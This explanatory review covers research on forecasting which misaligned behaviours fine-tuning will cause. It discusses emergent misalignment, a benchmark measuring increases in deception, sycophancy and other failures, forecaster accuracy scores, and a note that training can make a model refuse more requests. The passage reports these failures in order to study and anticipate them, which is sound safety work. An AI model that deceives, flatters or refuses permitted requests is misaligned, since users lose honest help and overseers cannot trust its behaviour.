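Researchers have a poor record of predicting surprising generalisation from a description of the data. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, by Soligo, Turner and others, reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. This is one result, and emergent misalignment became famous partly because it was unexpected, so the survey does not show how often experts are wrong about ordinary fine-tuning.

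*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions on a much larger scale. Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure significantly more common, and by a larger margin than harmless fine-tuning would.

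They scored forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. The 17 frontier models they prompted directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.45.

A system that divided the problem into parts reached 0.80 on new datasets and on models more capable than any it had learned from. It combines four numbers in a logistic regression:

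- how often this kind of failure increased in earlier training runs
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards this failure, according to an AI that inspects the data
- the strongest such push towards any of the failures
- how often the model chooses the bad answer before training

The regression relies almost entirely on the strongest push towards any failure, so it is probably better at identifying a generally harmful dataset than at predicting which failure will follow.

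The system's probabilities were also informative, with an average squared error of 0.134. Failures increased in about 22% of test cases, so always forecasting 22% would give an error of about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, ranked cases almost as well as the system but had an error of 0.206 because its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

The benchmark measures failures with multiple-choice questions, and good results on those may not carry over to conversations. Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real chat dataset. Models trained on the filtered data usually gave fewer bad multiple-choice answers, but the improvement in open-ended audits of GPT-4.1 was within the margin of error. All the training was SFT on about 1,000 examples, so the system's accuracy for RL or large mixed datasets is unknown.

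Forecasts can also use the model's internal representations of the training data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) correctly predicted that one behaviour would become more common in Qwen2.5-32B, while methods based on keywords or meaning predicted no change. But it forecast a rate of 23.2%, and the actual rate after training was 63.4%, so a developer could not have safely used the forecast as an upper limit.

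### What a developer can forecast today

Before training, a developer can screen a dataset for signs that it will cause broad harm and use a system prompt to look for likely side effects. Fine-tuning another model on the same data gives a better idea of which traits will change. If the developer has trained similar models before, their average drift gives a baseline, and measurements on the same pair of topics can give a rough estimate of the rate on a new topic once training is complete.

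There is no reliable way to predict how often the medical model will admit doubt on legal questions, in code or during the invoice task. Chen and colleagues forecast increases in bad behaviour, and Mukherjee and colleagues predicted unsafe and sycophantic advice across topics. Neither group tested how a desirable disposition weakens when the format changes or the model starts to use tools. A forecast also covers only the failures someone thought to ask about, so it would probably miss a trigger as specific as boredom on a fishing trip.

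Forecasts are therefore most useful for deciding what to test. If a system prompt or a trial on another model suggests that training a model to admit doubt will make it refuse more requests, the developer can measure refusals before and after training. Some tests should still cover traits and settings where no forecast predicts a change, because the known predictors miss many effects.
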